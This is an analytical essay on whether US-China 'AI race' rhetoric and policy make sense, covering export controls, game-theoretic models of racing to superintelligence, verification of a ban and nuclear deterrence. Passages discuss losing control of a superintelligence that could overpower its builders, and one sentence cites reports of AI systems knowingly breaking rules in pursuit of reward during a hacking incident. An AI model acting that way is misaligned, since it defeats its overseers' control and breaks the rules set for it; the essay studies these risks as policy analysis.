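In 2026 the American government moved toward controlling the release of top AI models, which few critics of race talk had predicted. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026)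 describes the result as licensing in practice.

The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026) argues that race talk ties digital technology to national security, and that a government that sees AI as a security matter may want to review and license American models as well as keep foreigners out. So race talk probably makes governments more willing to intervene in AI, but it does not determine whether they loosen or tighten the rules.

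### How China has responded

China has responded to the United States, but mostly to its actions rather than its rhetoric. Werner presents three Chinese measures as retaliation for American export controls: limits on exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need; faster development of Chinese chipmaking tools; and a $47.5 billion chip fund announced in May 2024. The fund was the third in a series that began in 2014, before American alarm about Chinese AI.

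Other accounts of the Chinese response also focus on chips. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a "snowball effect" fed by American technology controls and Chinese countermeasures. An analysis from UTS (2025), an Australian university, describes how Beijing summoned Nvidia over a suspected feature of its chips, which the company denied, and predicts that China will push harder for self-sufficiency. Even Chinese complaints about American attitudes tend to be about actions. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony, but his specific charges, which Abiri quotes, were that it built exclusive clubs and obstructed other countries' development.

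There is a little evidence that the words themselves matter. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan. At one meeting there, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails, according to Transformer. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes that race language is "not merely rhetorical", because it changes how policymakers, industries and the public in both countries understand the relationship. These are informed opinions, and the Shanghai remark describes a plausible way for American talk to weaken Chinese caution. But neither includes an example of a Chinese policy that changed because of such talk.

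A better-supported version of the argument is that race talk helped produce the chip controls, and China responded to the controls. In 2021 a commission chaired by Eric Schmidt warned of China's progress in AI and recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls in October 2022, and some of the officials behind them had worked for that commission or for research groups concerned with advanced AI. This sequence is consistent with the argument, but the controls had other motives too. Transformer itself reports that the idea of a race to artificial general intelligence gained much of its influence in the White House only after ChatGPT appeared, a month after the controls.

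Even in this version, China has not responded in kind. It has pursued independence in chips, which any country might do after losing its supplier. Its main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralize control of the country's computing power. China has also responded diplomatically by publishing an action plan for global AI governance, which Hine, in *AI's Great Power Paradox*, reads as a challenge to Washington to join in or look obstructive.

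Some critics say both that China is not racing to superintelligence and that American talk could push it to start. Rendall and colleagues make both claims, though they say only that China "may feel compelled" to race if the narrative takes hold. The claims are consistent, but Americans have been talking about an AI race since 2017. If that talk were a powerful cause of Chinese racing, there should be clearer signs by now. The critics can reply that the talk of superintelligence is more recent and that the Action Plan, which made the race official policy, is barely a year old.

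Americans treat Chinese progress as confirmation of the race story, as David Sacks did with DeepSeek's R1, but any Chinese success can seem to confirm it, whatever the cause. With R1, DeepSeek was copying OpenAI's method, and nothing suggests that it was responding to an American speech.

### Does rivalry produce the talk?

The simplest objection is that people talk about a race because there is a rivalry. The first event in Transformer's history supports this. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of losing a race followed. Niall Ferguson, writing for the Hoover Institution (2026), sees "two barely controlled AI races", one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. On that view, the competition would continue even if politicians stopped calling it a race.

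A real rivalry could produce talk of a race, and the talk could then make the rivalry worse. The second effect depends on the theory that rivals arm mainly in reaction to each other, which some security scholars dispute. *A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023) reviews the evidence from nuclear weapons. A classified RAND study completed in 1973 found that Soviet and American reactions to each other were slow and sporadic, and too varied for any general model. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary in the late 1970s, said of the Soviets, "When we build, they build. When we cut, they build." A Pentagon history finished in 1981 found that each side responded slowly and selectively, within limits set by its own budget, technology and military traditions.

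Costlow and colleagues' best example is China, which kept a small nuclear force for over half a century while the superpowers built enormous ones. By the time China began a rapid expansion, the American stockpile had shrunk by more than 80 percent since the fall of the Berlin Wall. They attribute the expansion to a decision by Xi Jinping rather than to anything the United States did.

They have a policy to defend, since they want the United States to be free to enlarge its nuclear forces. They dislike the phrase "arms race" because they fear it makes Congress too timid to build what deterrence requires, whereas Roff fears it encourages escalation. They also accept that states react to each other to some extent, which is enough to make a prophecy self-fulfilling. Nuclear weapons may also be a poor guide to AI, because a missile submarine takes decades to develop and build, while a company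 can copy a rival's AI method within months. Still, the Cold War record is a reason to doubt that American restraint, in words or in spending, would reliably produce Chinese restraint.

American policy has also been less consistent than the talk of a race. In 2025 the Trump administration resumed sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China (*Great Power Antinomies*, Phenomenal World, 2025), and it later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 with conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this repeated loosening as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing. David Sacks would disagree, because he thinks winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", so he counts selling chips to China as winning. Biden's officials thought winning meant keeping the same kind of chips out of China.

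## If superintelligence would be decisive, does it make sense to race?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Leopold Aschenbrenner had made the military case that June, writing that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". If he is right, the United States could not safely let anyone else build it first, whether or not China is racing now.

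In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) criticize this view starting from its own premises. The first is that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear powers could no longer defend themselves or deter attack. This would require a sudden jump in military power, since rivals could keep up with steady gains, and a way to defeat a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The second premise is that governments understand all this and put their own survival first.

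The commission's proposal was about AGI rather than superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think a country might gain from AGI mainly by spreading it through the economy, which does not require being first. Their critique therefore applies to the proposal only if AGI would lead quickly to superintelligence, as Aschenbrenner expects.

### War, loss of control and tyranny

If superintelligence would end China's ability to deter an attack, China has reason to treat an American project to build it as a threat to its existence and to stop the project before it succeeds. Chinese leaders might think they could launch a cyberattack, or a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories, without starting an all-out nuclear war. Some American advocates have given them grounds for worry. Dario Amodei, for example, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading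 to an "eternal 1991".

Katzke and Futerman consider three conditions under which a race might not carry a serious risk of war, and reject each of them:

- **Rivals do not realise what superintelligence would mean.** In that case they are not racing to build it, and the United States has no need to hurry.
- **The United States hides its progress.** Energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably give the project away. Soviet spies obtained key information even from the original Manhattan Project.
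- **Rivals expect to win, so they see no need to attack.** The race would then have to be dangerously close, with no time to spare for safety.

The first answer is too quick, because a government that is unaware today might become aware in five years, and the United States might want to be well ahead by then. The other two answers are stronger, and espionage makes the problem worse. If rivals can steal the results, they can keep pace with little effort. If they cannot, they have more reason to attack, and the tight security that keeps spies out may concentrate the project in a few places that are easier to destroy.

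The next danger is that nobody can control the superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but argue that it would be both worse and more likely if superintelligence were militarily decisive. A system able to defeat any army could also defeat the country that built it. Loss of control would be more likely because a decisive advantage requires very rapid improvement, which leaves little time to work out how to control each new system, and a race draws people and money away from that work. The claim about severity follows directly from the military premise, but the claim about likelihood depends on how hard control turns out to be. Rendall and colleagues cite reports from August 2026 on a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

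Even a superintelligence under firm control could end American democracy. The company, project leader or security agency that controlled it would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. This weakens the argument for racing to defend democracy. It matters less to a government that cares only about the state's survival, since a state can survive the loss of its democracy. It also matters less to China's leaders, who don't govern a liberal democracy, though they might still fear that whoever ran the project would replace them.

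### Two games and two thresholds

Advocates of racing often treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side would rather race only if it expects the other to race.

They illustrate this with a game in which each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their printed table matches these payoffs only if each cell lists the column player's payoff first. Under the usual convention, which lists the row player's payoff first, the side that held back alone would get 2 and the racer 0, so holding back would always be best and there would be no dilemma.

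These numbers imply a threshold for when holding back is better than racing, though Katzke and Futerman do not calculate it. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. On average, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when 10*p* is more than 1 + *p*, which means *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. A government with these payoffs should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race.

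An example elsewhere in the same paper points the other way. Suppose the US government sees a 10 percent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own. Katzke and Futerman accept that such a government would build superintelligence. Holding back would be safer only if the government were more than 90 percent confident that China would also hold back.

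The thresholds differ so much because the two examples assume different levels of danger. In the second, the confidence required is 100 percent minus the risk that building superintelligence leads to disaster, so the threshold would fall to 11 percent only if that risk were 89 percent.

Katzke and Futerman could reply that the 10 percent covers only loss of control. Suppose there is also a 20 percent chance of war and a 20 percent chance of tyranny at home, and the government considers each as bad as a Chinese victory. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58 percent, so Washington would need about 58 percent confidence in China. But I have no better basis for the two extra figures than anyone else, and without firmer ones the premises don't show that racing is dangerous enough to be a mistake.

 

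In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give a more general condition. In their model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and one of them is certain to build AGI first. Being first is worth *A* and being second is worth *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. Acceleration by either country creates a shared risk that lowers the expected value for both by *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, that is, if the expected gain from accelerating exceeds the expected loss from the shared risk.

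Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and the slower country has a one in four chance of winning. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of winning by 0.25, which is worth 0.25 × 80, or 20. If the shared risk lowers each country's payoff by less than 20, each accelerates whatever the other does. If it lowers the payoff by more than 20, it is stable for both to stay at the normal pace, but also for both to accelerate.

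This model exposes a gap in *The Manhattan Trap*. A decisive military advantage makes racing more dangerous, as Katzke and Futerman argue, but it also makes winning more valuable, and their premises don't guarantee that the danger rises more. The RAND model is itself biased towards racing, because it assumes that a second country that accelerates adds no further risk. It also leaves out the option of nobody building AGI. A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse and proliferation, and concludes that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

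In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs in three steps. First, they lower the value of mutual racing because of the risk of catastrophe. Then they lower the value of racing alone because a lead may not be decisive. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint because cooperation would bring benefits of its own.

| Payoff to a country | Katzke and Futerman | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: start | After two steps | After three steps |
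|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence in the rival needed for restraint to pay | Over 1/9 | None is enough | None is enough | Over 1/3 |

After two steps, racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races, so the case for restraint depends on the last step, the benefits of cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to rely on the order of the payoffs rather than the exact numbers, and the same caution applies to the 1/9 threshold.

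### Checking that nobody is building it

Trust is easier if each side can see what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often also reveal military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that agreements work best when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian uses and when the technology is not used throughout the economy. AI in general does not meet either condition.

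Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence could pass these tests. No economy depends on a system that does not exist yet, and a project to build one would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can detect. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further checks. States could also keep their military AI out of the data centres that inspectors visit. The checks need not be perfect, because in a trust dilemma a country wants to cheat only if it expects the other to cheat.

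A superintelligence project is hard to tell from an ordinary commercial one, because companies already use huge data centres to train general-purpose models, and some openly aim at superintelligence. Satellites can show a data centre but not what is running inside it. Miles Brundage, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that outside signals alone could separate authorised from unauthorised computing. He suggests making countries account for most of their computing power, so that little "dark compute" remains unexplained. In the same collection, Vaynman and Volpe say AI lies in a "dead zone" for traditional arms control. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for making military systems recognisable.

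Better algorithms are a more lasting problem. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that a ban would be harder to verify if developers needed much less hardware, or could spread training across many sites. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run people will be able to build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would then no longer be enough, because many others could build it too. A ban might still allow years of safety research, but something else would have to replace it.

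### Would it defeat nuclear weapons?

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, political scientist James Fearon rejects the premise that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons almost at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse in full. The defender could add decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a country could smuggle bombs across a border or send them by underwater drone.

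Fearon's example is North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with America's but whose nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. He thinks even enormous economic growth from AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another. He therefore sees little reason for an all-out race, and worries more about AI helping terrorists make biological weapons.

Fearon's argument undermines Aschenbrenner's reason for racing and Katzke and Futerman's reason for expecting war. It doesn't undermine Katzke and Futerman's practical conclusion against racing, since a country has less need to be first if it can survive being second. Rendall and colleagues are less confident that anyone can know the limits of what a superintelligence could do. They compare people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon makes an exception to his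 own argument for highly effective mind control.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that an advanced system might be decisive against today's AI but not against a rival only slightly behind. The leader might need to be, say, fifteen generations ahead rather than one. Such a lead would be hard to keep, because companies could not yet stop a determined state from stealing their models.

### Would a rival strike first?

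False beliefs about AI could still start a war. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, points out that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. But he also notes that China might prefer to let American companies go first and then copy them, in which case an attack would destroy the research it hoped to steal.

Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a country would stop a rival's AI project by attacking it. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They do not rule out an attack, because the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think one would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at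 great speed. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that fell behind regularly turned to military force, though people playing a game about superintelligence already take it seriously, and real leaders may not.

If war is unlikely, the case for restraint weakens but does not disappear. Removing the 20 percent chance of war from the earlier illustration lowers the risk of building from about 42 to 28 percent and raises the confidence Washington needs in China from about 58 to 72 percent.

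Some strategists would use the threat of attack to prevent a race. In 2025, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had both warned against letting China catch up, proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction" with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. States would deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any such project, with missile strikes as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but would become very dangerous if better security made sabotage impossible and left missile strikes as the only threat. They are unsure whether governments should try it.

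### Can a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner accepts that superintelligence could be dangerous and treats this as another reason to get ahead. He argues that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to spend extra time on safety, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

Probably the best argument for racing is that a country needs a lead to pause without falling behind. But a lead large enough for a useful pause is also the kind most likely to alarm a rival that believes it would bring a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan requires China not to attack first, and then either to accept American terms or to lose a confrontation without doing more harm than Americans could bear. It also requires an American government that would use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign of that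 in the Trump administration.

Supporters of speed can reply that safety researchers need powerful systems to study, and that those systems can help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have only half as long to make progress with each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. This assumes that a race does not also double the effort going into safety, which seems a fair assumption when everyone is trying to be first.

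Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed in her contribution to the RAND collection. She thinks the most dangerous period is just before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have and may misjudge them. Reaching AGI sooner would shorten that period, and AGI might then help leaders foresee how a crisis could escalate. But her argument depends on governments being able to see one another's test results and roughly how much computing each project used. Kreps admits that a country may put itself at a disadvantage if it discloses this and its rival does not, and the temptation to hide grows with the prize for being first. Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks competition already leads companies to cut corners. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did.

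Katja Grace calls the competition a "Trojan horse race", in which a city gains nothing by being first to drag the horse through its gates. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that AI itself might win. They recommend that countries share methods for keeping AI under control even if they agree on nothing else, because no government benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also look for measures that do not depend on a treaty. They want the United States to prepare for disasters and for hostile military uses of AI, whatever the pace of development. Neither approach requires much trust in China, though a method that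 makes AI easier to control may also make it more useful to a rival's army.
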